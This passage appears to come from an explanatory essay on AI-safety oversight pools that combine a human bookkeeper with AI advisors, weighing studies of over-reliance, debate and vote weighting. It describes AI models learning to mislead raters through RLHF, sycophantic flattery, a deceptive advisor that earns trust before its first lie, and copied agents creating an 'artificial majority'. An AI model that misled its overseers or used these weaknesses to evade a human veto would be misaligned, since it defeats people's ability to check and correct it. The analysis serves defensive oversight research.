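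People were right when the model was wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, and this is the more important number for a pool of advisors. Choosing between human and AI answers by confidence added just 0.4 points to the model's accuracy. The model was wrong on 31.1 percent of questions, so people got about 29 percent of its mistakes right. Some of that was luck, since random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, although many of these questions had more than four options or none.

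This would make s about 71 percent in the earlier formula for a bookkeeper who shares some of the AI advisors' failures. The pool would then let through about 3.6 percent of bad deletions, compared with 5.0 percent for three AI advisors. Shi and colleagues' results gave 3.2 percent, so the two studies roughly agree.

The questions people got right involved familiar kinds of deception. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed warning signs they knew from everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. In Hidden Agenda, people caught attempts to manipulate the user, and the model caught technical threats. The bookkeeper would presumably also do best with familiar warning signs, such as a change to a supplier's bank details at midnight, which they would know is wrong even though they may not understand the script that made it.

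These people were not experts, and Xu and colleagues write that the results could be very different with experts. The researchers also looked for tests on which AI already did much better than untrained people, so part of the gap comes from their choice of tests. Because the tests are public, GPT-5-mini may have seen some of the questions in training.

GPT-5-mini is also far behind the models of late 2026, and people compare much less favorably with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels in ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

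People who know the job can evidently still criticize a model's ordinary office work, even if the model is better than people at puzzles. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Judging research proposals

Xu and colleagues needed questions with known answers, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used a task without them, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. A safety pool may have to make similar judgments if AI systems start to plan their own safety research.

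Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. After the discussions, judgments a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of other researchers 68 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues measured this agreement against researchers from the other pair, so the improvement can't come merely from two people persuading each other. Judgments held with medium or weak confidence stayed near chance.

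For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident in their choice and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. The other models' rates were all within the range that guessing could produce, with the lowest at about 41 percent. Baig and colleagues write that it is hard to say which models are better with so few pairs.

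Fable 5 did poorly partly because models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to concentrate on that. It agreed with the researchers on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. Developers can probably train this tendency out, and Baig and colleagues expect that future models could close the gap.

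The comparison also slightly favors people because, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *TASTE*, the researchers could discuss their judgments and the models couldn't. A co-author conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. A single researcher giving a first impression might not have beaten Fable 5.

A larger problem is that the 77 percent figure measures agreement, not whether the chosen research would have worked. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that judgments of ideas often flip once the ideas have been tried. Its own test avoids this problem by using points in long tasks where an agent could have gone either way and the record shows which direction turned out better. A model trained on such choices gave advice that raised another agent's success rate from 14.6 to 33.7 percent. So where results come back quickly,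 models can learn judgment from them and may not need human opinions for long.

In political science, models already seem good at planning research but weaker at choosing what to research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies, but their questions were mostly no better. Hall and Myers also cite broader analyses that rate AI's ability to direct its own research above a human expert baseline.

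*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that researchers in the same fields later published. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals only slightly lower on presentation, and the gap was largest on chances of success. AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper were rated lowest. That could mean the ideas were bad, as the paper concludes, but experts may also be too hard on ideas their field has never tried.

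A 17-point lead over 92 pairs is limited evidence. Still, it is one of the few recent results in which people clearly outperformed leading models at judging something difficult, and they needed expertise and an hour of argument to do it.

### Checking instead of producing

The usual reply to the objection is that people can check work they couldn't have done. Most people can't compose a crossword but can see that a word doesn't fit.

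Mathematics provides a recent example. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra has already helped to solve long-open mathematical problems, which very few people could have done. But a trained reader who could not have invented a proof can still find a wrong sign in it by following a single line of calculation, and that one error can invalidate the whole proof.

If the proof is also written in a form that a computer can check, people have much less to judge. A small program verifies every step, and a mathematician only needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem as stated in the paper. That can be tricky, but it is usually far easier than reading the proof.

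A designer can often arrange something similar. The bookkeeper can't read the new backup program, but they can ask the agent to restore last year's accounts from it and compare the closing balance with a printed copy. This is a good test of whether the program restores files, but it wouldn't reveal that the program also sends the accounts to a stranger, because the bookkeeper can only check for problems that somebody has thought of.

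frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, draws the line in about the same place for safety research. Tasks with a numerical result that anyone can verify can go even to AI systems that nobody trusts. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into numbers at all.

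### One good objection

Debate is another way to make checking easier. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this with AI models as judges. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model also gave its opinion of the answer. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct.

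In three of the five model pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect answers equally. The judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers, which is the most important improvement for a safety pool. One of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 13 percent of the puzzles itself.

One of the programming problems shows how this worked. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number s. The size of a branch is the number of points in it, and each point starts a branch. The first model's program rejected s as too small only if it was less than n. But the smallest possible total comes from a tree with one central point and all the others attached directly to it. The branch that starts at the centre has n points and each of the others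 has one, so the total is

$$n + (n-1) = 2n - 1$$

Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem, found that they worked, and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge checked it independently by trying n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total can't be less than 5, and rejected the program. The judge only had to do one small sum, which it wouldn't have thought of on its own, rather than solve the problem.

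In the other two pairs, debate made almost no difference. In one failure, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong answer when n was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly showed the program handling that case separately, and dismissed the objection. With that pair of models, judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking 82 percent of the time without a critic, but only 31 percent with one.

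In all five pairs, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone was not enough to make debate help. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single objection worked as well as a longer exchange. This suits a bookkeeper who has time to read one objection to a deletion but not a transcript.

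People have done less well with this kind of help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, each with two possible answers. They could discuss the questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, and people who consulted it were right 69 percent of the time. Those who also read its arguments for both answers reached 73 percent, which was no better than accepting the model's answers.

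In a second experiment, 106 freelancers read answers by GPT-4 and researched them online. Half also got a list of questions from the model to guide their research. The list didn't help overall, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues don't take these results as a verdict on the whole approach, because the models were old and one round of arguments is a weak form of debate. But they also re-examined a well-known success from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to an AI model did better on difficult questions than either the people or the model did alone. On the factual questions, people who exchanged fewer messages with the model were more often right, and accuracy was highest when they exchanged none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people gave their own answer when they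 knew it and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

That strategy can beat both the person and the model, and it is fine on easy questions. But on questions the bookkeeper doesn't understand, it amounts to copying the AI's vote.

### Splitting a task into parts

Like Shi and colleagues, Xu and colleagues had an AI split tasks and share the parts with people. They tried this on the questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question into about nine parts on average, answered every part, and passed a part to a person when its confidence was below 80 percent. It then combined the answers.

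On the 122 test questions from this group, splitting lowered people's accuracy from 35.2 to 29.5 percent. The results differed enormously by subject.

| Type of question | Number | People alone | AI alone | With the task split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that need a web search | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| Long reading passages | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
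| Expert academic questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| Deception, all three tests | 17 | 52.9% | 82.4% | 0% |

Combining people and the model worked most clearly on facts that need a web search, where almost half of the parts went to people and the combination did better than either alone. For example, a question about which of three directors was born first divides into three birthdays that anyone can look up. The gain on reading passages is less impressive because people improved mainly by letting the model do the work. Only 0.5 percent of those parts went to people, and the final accuracy was exactly the model's own.

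Splitting the 17 deception questions into subtasks produced no right answers, while people working alone had got nine right. One question used a conversation in which an AI system that was supposed to be helping with a garden might have been deceptive. The model made subtasks out of the gardening advice and didn't ask anyone whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

The numbers are tiny, and better instructions might well fix this particular mistake, as Xu and colleagues suggest. But the mistake exposes a weakness in any scheme where an AI system decides what people get to see. If the server agent splits "should I delete this folder?" into questions about the folder's size, age and file format, the bookkeeper can answer every one correctly without learning that the folder holds the accounts. Somebody other than the agent should write at least one of the questions, and the original question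 should always be included.

### What people want

Finally, people don't need technical ability to know what they want, and AI systems may still be surprisingly bad at working that out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and that it is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but another AI advisor might approve that kind of failure when the user would reject it.

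*TASTE* offers some firmer support, because its test defines the right answers as what experienced researchers prefer, and models predicted those preferences poorly. But the researchers were hardly better than chance at matching one another's preferences before they had talked, which limits the argument. Shi and colleagues' tasks on bias and fairness also limit it, since the AI was often right on those tasks when people were wrong.

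People's advantage therefore seems strongest in judging their own wishes and much weaker in judging anyone else's. A stranger recruited online has no special insight into whether a company would rather lose last year's accounts or pay for a bigger disk, but the company's bookkeeper does, even if every AI system in the pool is a far better accountant. To use that insight, though, the bookkeeper needs to know that the accounts are at risk, and if the question is technical enough, they may have to take an AI system's word for that.

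## How AI systems influence the people meant to check them

If the bookkeeper has to rely on an AI system to explain what a request would do, the two can easily fail together. The mixed pool described earlier let through only 1.0 percent of bad deletions because the bookkeeper's failures were independent of the AI advisors' failures. In practice, the AI advisors may summarise the request for the bookkeeper, explain what the folder is for and show how they voted. When they are wrong but convincing, the bookkeeper may be wrong too.

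Let w be the chance that, when the common cause has corrupted both AI advisors, they talk the bookkeeper out of a correct judgment. The bookkeeper would be wrong on 20 percent of those questions anyway, so the earlier formula for the pool's failure rate becomes

$$0.05 \times (0.2 + 0.8\,w) + 0.0005$$

If w is zero, this is 1.0 percent, as before. If the AI advisors persuade the bookkeeper half the time, it is about 3.0 percent. If they always do, it is 5.05 percent, which is no better than with three AI advisors.

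A test of the bookkeeper's unaided judgment can't measure w. The bookkeeper's errors could be completely unrelated to the AI advisors' errors when they work separately, and the bookkeeper could still approve whatever the AI advisors recommend. This can happen even if the AI advisors don't intend it, because an honest model that is wrong but writes clearly can be very persuasive.

### Help that passes on mistakes

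Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice when one would have judged correctly without it. Shi and colleagues found signs of it when they gave people AI help on the safety questions described earlier. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into parts and filled in most of them.

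On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7 percent of the time without help and 20.6 percent of the time with the list of answers. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, splitting the task lowered accuracy from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. On the questions the models got right, the list raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points and splitting the task raised it by 11.5. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed, from 62.5 percent without help to 61.7 with the list and 64.5 with the split task. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that splitting the task had helped.

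For the server pool, the questions that the AI gets wrong matter most. The earlier estimate that the pool would let through 3.2 percent of bad deletions was based on people's unaided answers to those questions. With either kind of help, people got nearly 80 percent of them wrong, which raises the estimate to 4.0 percent. Three AI advisors would let through 5.0 percent, so the help removes almost half of the protection that the person adds.

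In the robot tasks, people working alone correctly judged 89.7 percent of the detailed unsafe plans. This fell to 81.2 percent with the list of answers and 84.9 percent with split tasks, so they missed roughly one unsafe plan in five or six instead of one in ten. They also judged more of the safe plans correctly, so if they had held a veto, they would have blocked fewer safe plans but let more unsafe ones through.

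Offering several answers did little to stop people from choosing the wrong one. When the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on questions about lying and 16 percent on questions about which chatbot reply a user preferred. Random picks from a list of three would have been right a third of the time. The researchers had hidden the model's ranking, so people weren't simply deferring to it. The model may have argued better for its top-ranked answer, or people may have found the same wrong answer attractive anyway.

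Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish what effect the help had. They tried each method with only one model, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the model. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people, so the advice people saw may have differed from the answers the researchers scored. Over-reliance is still the most likely explanation, because the drop was large and similar for two different kinds of help.

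Choosing between the human and AI answers afterwards, based on how confident each was, didn't undo the damage from the list of answers. On questions the model got wrong, individual people with the list were still 7.2 points less accurate than unaided people after this step. With split tasks, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the gains on the other questions disappeared, because the system already used the AI's answer on 60 to 70 percent of questions and gained little from people who had learned to agree with it.

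### Several AI advisors who agree

The bookkeeper in a mixed pool may see two or three AI opinions at once. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to such panels. In their study, 348 online workers each made 50 predictions about a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. The workers gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisors, and then gave a final answer. Each advisor was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the workers' first answers.

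People often dropped a right answer when all three advisors on a panel agreed on the wrong one. They were much more likely to keep it if one of the three dissented.

| Task | Kept a right answer against three wrong AI advisors | Kept a right answer against two wrong AI advisors and one dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

When people had been right, the unanimous panels therefore won them over between 58 and 79 percent of the time. If w were that high in the server case, the pool would let through 3.4 to 4.2 percent of bad deletions. These figures are probably too pessimistic for a bookkeeper who recognises the accounts and so has information the AI advisors lack. The workers were guessing about strangers from a few facts, and one reported ignoring the panel whenever they felt confident.

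Following a unanimous panel was also sensible in this experiment, since unanimous panels were more accurate than people. But the bookkeeper can't tell whether three matching approvals come from independent advisors or copies of one model. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that somebody could exploit this by copying AI agents to create an "artificial majority".

Three AI advisors made people more accurate than one did on two of three tasks, but five gave no further improvement. A single dissenter on a panel of five made people less likely to switch to the majority view on two tasks, but didn't reliably help them keep correct answers. Giving the advisors names, faces and a conversational tone made no measurable difference to accuracy.

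A designer could show the bookkeeper one AI opinion instead of several matching ones. Having one AI advisor always argue against the deletion might also help, although people would probably learn to ignore an advisor that objected to everything.

### Training that rewards persuasion

Developers can also make a model more persuasive without meaning to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Any weakness in people's judgment can then lead to the reward hacking described earlier.

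In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to check each answer and ten minutes to check each program. Training barely made the models more accurate, but people's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent. The trained models invented evidence for their answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

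This result is now much less convincing. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The model that supplied the reward wasn't given the stories, so training could only reward arguments that sounded good, not correct answers. When the researchers gave the full stories to both the reward model and the model being trained, and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell.

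Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

The original researchers defend their design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that many companies still cut long inputs, and that hiding the stories from the reward model simulates reviewers who are too busy to check a long document. The corrected experiment is the better guide to ordinary training, but the second argument applies to the bookkeeper who can't read 40,000 lines of code. If approval depends only on how the request sounds, training on that approval can't teach the agent to write a safe backup program.

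Other work supports the general worry. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent, but also increased four kinds of misleading language in a simulated marketplace. One was paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

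Chandna and colleagues accept that models have learned to mislead people in commercial use, but attribute this to training on feedback from users rather than from paid raters. A company that trained the server agent on the bookkeeper's daily approvals would be training it on user feedback. The agent could gradually learn which descriptions of a folder lead the bookkeeper to approve, and those descriptions might also work on the AI advisors. Keeping the bookkeeper's votes out of the agent's training data would avoid this. That isn't possible for raters, because their job is to supply training data.

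### Human votes that come from AI

People can also consult an AI system without telling anyone. A rater who earns a fixed fee per answer might paste each question into a chatbot and submit the reply. The designer then counts one human vote and one AI vote, even though both came from AI.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using AI. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60 percent had noticed it, so some of the others may have missed it. Nine respondents admitted to using AI to answer parts of the survey itself.

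Estimates of how many online workers use AI for their tasks vary. Velutharambath and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 40 percent for text-writing tasks. They also cite a study in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, a popular recruitment platform, said they used AI for open questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study in which up to 24 percent did so even after researchers asked them not to. The later version of that paper, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons.

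There is less agreement about AI agents that complete whole studies on their own. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, ran a reaction-time test with 39 participants and found several whose timings looked more like simulated data than human performance. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, reports a comparison of 5,200 participants on ten platforms. Outside Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the detection rate for agents was 1 percent or less.

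Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in reporting a low rate. Bradley also writes that the flagged answers looked like the work of old-fashioned bots, and that when his team tested AI agents, they did at least as well as people on nearly every measure of quality. The low rate could therefore mean that there were few agents or that the checks missed good ones. The rate also doesn't count people who paste questions into a chatbot by hand.

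Most of these estimates concern written answers, where a chatbot saves the most effort. Clicking "approve" is already quick, so raters who only choose between two buttons may cheat less often. But if the bookkeeper copied a third of their answers from a chatbot that shared the AI advisors' false belief, the pool would let through 2.4 percent of bad deletions instead of 1.0 percent.

Hidden AI use may also have distorted the evidence on mixed pools. Shi and colleagues recruited their raters through Prolific. If some of the supposedly unaided raters used AI, the study would have overstated how closely people's mistakes resemble the models' mistakes. A bookkeeper who works without AI might then add more protection than those results suggest.

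### Detecting copied answers

Researchers who suspect AI use mostly look for unusually fast answers or a writing style typical of AI. Only five of the 44 respondents in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues had used an automatic detector, and no detector is reliable. The writing offers no clues when the answer is just yes or no.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to score crowd workers when some of their answers may come from an AI model and the correct answers are unknown. The task's designer first puts the same questions to an AI model and groups the questions by the model's answers. Within each group, a worker gains a point for agreeing with another worker on the same question and loses a point for agreeing when the two answers come from different questions. The worker's score is the average of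 these points, and it measures what the worker knows beyond the AI model's answers.

For example, take 100 deletion requests that the AI model approves, of which ten are harmful. Two honest bookkeepers each spot eight of the ten, independently, and never object to a good request. On the same request, they agree 96.8 percent of the time. On requests chosen separately, they agree 85.3 percent of the time, simply because both usually approve. Each gets a score of

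$$0.968 - 0.853 = 0.115$$

A worker who copies the AI model approves all 100 requests. An honest bookkeeper approves 92 of them, so the copier agrees with the bookkeeper 92 percent of the time whether or not they are looking at the same request, and therefore scores zero.

The method needs several people to answer many of the same questions, so it suits a large group of raters better than a company with one bookkeeper. It works best if the designer queries the same model the raters copy from. Zhang and colleagues tested its assumptions on two sets of subjective questions with five language models. When the copied answers and the designer's answers came from the same model, human answers stayed more closely related to one another than AI answers did.

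Someone who thinks about a question first and then mixes in the AI's answer is harder to catch, and Zhang and colleagues write that detecting this may require checking many answers against the truth. An honest person who relies too much on the AI behaves in roughly the same way. The score could be useful even where nobody is cheating. For example, if bookkeepers' scores fell to nearly zero after their company gave them an AI assistant, they would no longer be adding much.

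### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments provide the best evidence for a way to help people without misleading them. Their AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, gave a verdict and estimated its own confidence. The researchers divided raters into ten groups. One group worked without AI help, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output or two opposing arguments. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. It was right on only 60.5 percent of them.

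Showing raters the AI's search results and quotations without its reasoning or verdict worked best. On sentences that the AI judged correctly, raters with this evidence were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for raters working alone. On sentences that the AI got wrong, the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hiding the AI's conclusion preserved the useful evidence, because the AI could find useful pages and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

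Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together did even better when the AI was right, reaching 86 percent, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score to a bare verdict also led to over-reliance. The two opposing arguments had no measurable effect, perhaps because the text was so long that raters ignored it.

When people who had evidence judged the uncertain sentences and the AI judged the rest, accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent when the people were unaided. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since raters from the earlier experiments could take part again.

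By the third round, the same pool of raters had become more practised. Their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate overall. A bookkeeper who checks requests every day is more like these practised raters than like the beginners, so a company that tests an assistant on new staff should test it again a few months later.

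Even at its best, the evidence mainly improved people's judgments on sentences that the AI got right. In a pool with a veto, this would mean fewer needless objections but little improvement on questions the AI advisors get wrong. The assistant was also honest. A deceptive AI advisor could choose true quotations that give a false impression, and hiding its verdict wouldn't help much. The bookkeeper would still need the separate connection to the server suggested earlier.

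### Judging before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, and Shi and colleagues want researchers to test it on questions where the AI is confident and wrong. But all of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants answered first, and many still gave up correct answers when a panel disagreed with them.

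For a pool, the simple solution is to count the bookkeeper's first answer. If the bookkeeper objects before seeing any advice, the deletion stops, and the AI advisors can't persuade the bookkeeper to withdraw the objection. To avoid blocking too many good deletions, the company could let the bookkeeper withdraw an objection after opening the folder, but not after only reading the AI advisors' reasons. If the bookkeeper approves at first and the advice reveals a problem, they can still object.

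Isolating people from the AI advisors works for "tmp_archive", which the bookkeeper can recognise without help. It doesn't work for the new backup program, because a bookkeeper who can't read code can't form a useful first answer alone. Isolation keeps people independent of the AI advisors, but on hard tasks it also denies them the help they need to judge competently.

Whether a human advisor does better alone or with help depends on the kind of help. Suppose a bookkeeper working alone would approve 95 percent of the harmful programs that both AI advisors had wrongly approved because of a common cause. If a trial restoration of last year's accounts lowered that to 70 percent, the pool's failure rate would fall from 4.8 to 3.5 percent, and the help would be worthwhile. If an AI-written summary raised it to 100 percent, the bookkeeper would do better without it.

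A company that can afford two bookkeepers could show the advice to only one of them and give each a veto, though this would cause more needless blocks. A company with one bookkeeper could run the test proposed earlier for human final judges, recording the bookkeeper's answers before and after they read the wrong advice. The share of correct objections that turn into approvals is an estimate of w.

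## How much weight to give advisors of unequal ability

A bookkeeper who judges independently can still be outvoted. So far every advisor's answer has counted equally, but if the AI advisors are right far more often than the bookkeeper, a designer will be tempted to give the AI advisors' answers more weight.

### Votes weighted by accuracy

Suppose that several advisors answer a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. Both answers are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The rule that is right most often then adds up weighted votes, and an advisor who is right with probability p gets a weight of

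$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The economists Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), report that Shapley had proved it separately and that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already knew the mathematics.

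The formula follows from how independent evidence combines. If an advisor who is right 95 percent of the time calls a deletion safe, that answer is 19 times as likely for a safe deletion as for a harmful one. With several independent advisors, these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

An AI advisor with 95 percent accuracy gets a weight of 2.94, and a person with 70 percent accuracy gets 0.85. It takes four such people to overrule the AI, and when all four disagree with it, they are right about 61 percent of the time.

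| Accuracy of the AI advisor | Weight | People at 70% needed to overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 9 |

Weak advisors can improve a group that already has strong ones. Shapley and Grofman give the example of two members who are right 90 percent of the time and three who are right 60 percent of the time. An equal vote of all five is right only 87.7 percent of the time, which is worse than either strong member alone. With the best weights, the group is right 92.7 percent of the time, because the two strong members decide whenever they agree and the majority of the other three decides when they don't.

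In other groups the weak members have no influence. If one AI advisor is right 95 percent of the time, up to three people who are each right 70 percent of the time can never change the result. Game theorists call a member with no influence a dummy. An advisor's power depends on who else is in the pool, even though their weight depends only on their own accuracy.

### Counting copies once

Three AI advisors that are each 95 percent accurate have a combined weight of 8.83 if the designer counts them as independent, so it takes eleven people to overrule them. If the three are copies that always agree, they should have the weight of one advisor, and four people should be enough. If ten people object to a deletion and the three copies approve it, counting the copies as independent lets them win by 8.83 to 8.47. The correct odds are about 250 to 1 that the people are right, provided that their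 errors are independent of one another and of the model's.

Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping advisors who make similar mistakes into blocs, working out each bloc's accuracy, and giving each bloc a single weight. This works well as long as the blocs' errors are nearly independent. They may not be in a pool of humans and AIs, since the errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41 on Shi and colleagues' safety questions.

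It can also be hard to tell which advisors belong to the same bloc. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two chatbot replies. The three models come from different companies and were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, so a designer might well have treated them as independent. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. If the models were counted as three independent judges, they would outweigh eight people who are each right 70 percent of the time. About five such people would outweigh them if they were counted as 1.4, though that number is only a rough guide to how the models vote.

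Dependence can also mean that one advisor's error makes another's less likely. Shapley and Grofman imagine an opponent who can deceive or bribe exactly one of three voters on every question. At least one voter is then wrong each time, so a unanimous vote must be wrong. The best rule is to follow a two-to-one majority but do the opposite of what a unanimous group recommends. No set of weights can produce that rule, so a designer needs to know how the advisors fail as well as how often.

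### How the formula silences the bookkeeper

On the earlier figures for the server pool, each AI advisor is right on about 90 percent of questions and the bookkeeper on 80 percent, so their weights are 2.23, 2.23 and 1.39. Any two outweigh the third, which makes the weighted vote a majority vote. When the common cause misleads both AI advisors and the bookkeeper objects, they outvote the bookkeeper, even though the designer added the bookkeeper for that case.

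Even after correcting for the common cause, the two AI advisors together outweigh the bookkeeper. They are both right about 16 times as often as they are both wrong, which gives them a joint weight of 2.80, twice the bookkeeper's. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, the bookkeeper would be right in about one in five of these disputes.

But the formula also assumes that losing the accounts is no worse than keeping a useless folder. When one choice is better by default, Shapley and Grofman keep the same weights but require more than a simple majority. In the server case, the agent should delete a folder only if the weight in favour exceeds the weight against by more than ln β, where β is Sah and Stiglitz's ratio of expected losses to expected gains.

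Suppose that 1 percent of requests are harmful and that a harmful deletion does 1,000 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. Then β is about 10, the required margin is 2.31, and the correct weights give each advisor a veto. If all three advisors approve, the margin is 2.80 + 1.39 = 4.18 after rounding, and the agent deletes the folder. If only the bookkeeper objects, the margin falls to 1.41 and the agent keeps the folder. If only one AI advisor objects, the two AI votes cancel out, which leaves a margin of 1.39, and the agent again keeps the folder.

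Now suppose the designer overlooks the common cause and counts the AI advisors as independent. Their joint weight rises to 4.45, the margin over the bookkeeper's objection becomes 3.06, and the agent deletes the accounts. A mistake about how the AI advisors fail can therefore remove the bookkeeper's veto without anyone intending to.

### Earning trust and spending it

An advisor that plans to deceive can gain weight by answering honestly until the question it cares about comes up. A standard cautious estimate of accuracy after n right answers and no wrong ones is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which gives a weight of ln(n + 1). After a thousand right answers, the advisor's weight is 6.9, and overruling it takes nine people who are each right 70 percent of the time. After a million, it takes seventeen. The advisor's first lie would carry all of that weight, and nothing in its record would have revealed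 the plan.

A designer can cap an advisor's weight, however good its record. With a cap of 2.94, four people could always overrule the advisor. But four mistaken people could then also overrule an honest advisor that is almost never wrong.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

The formula needs each advisor's true accuracy, and measuring that requires questions with known answers. Even 100 such questions leave a lot of uncertainty. An AI advisor that gets 95 of them right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 89 to 98 percent, so it could take three to five people to overrule it.

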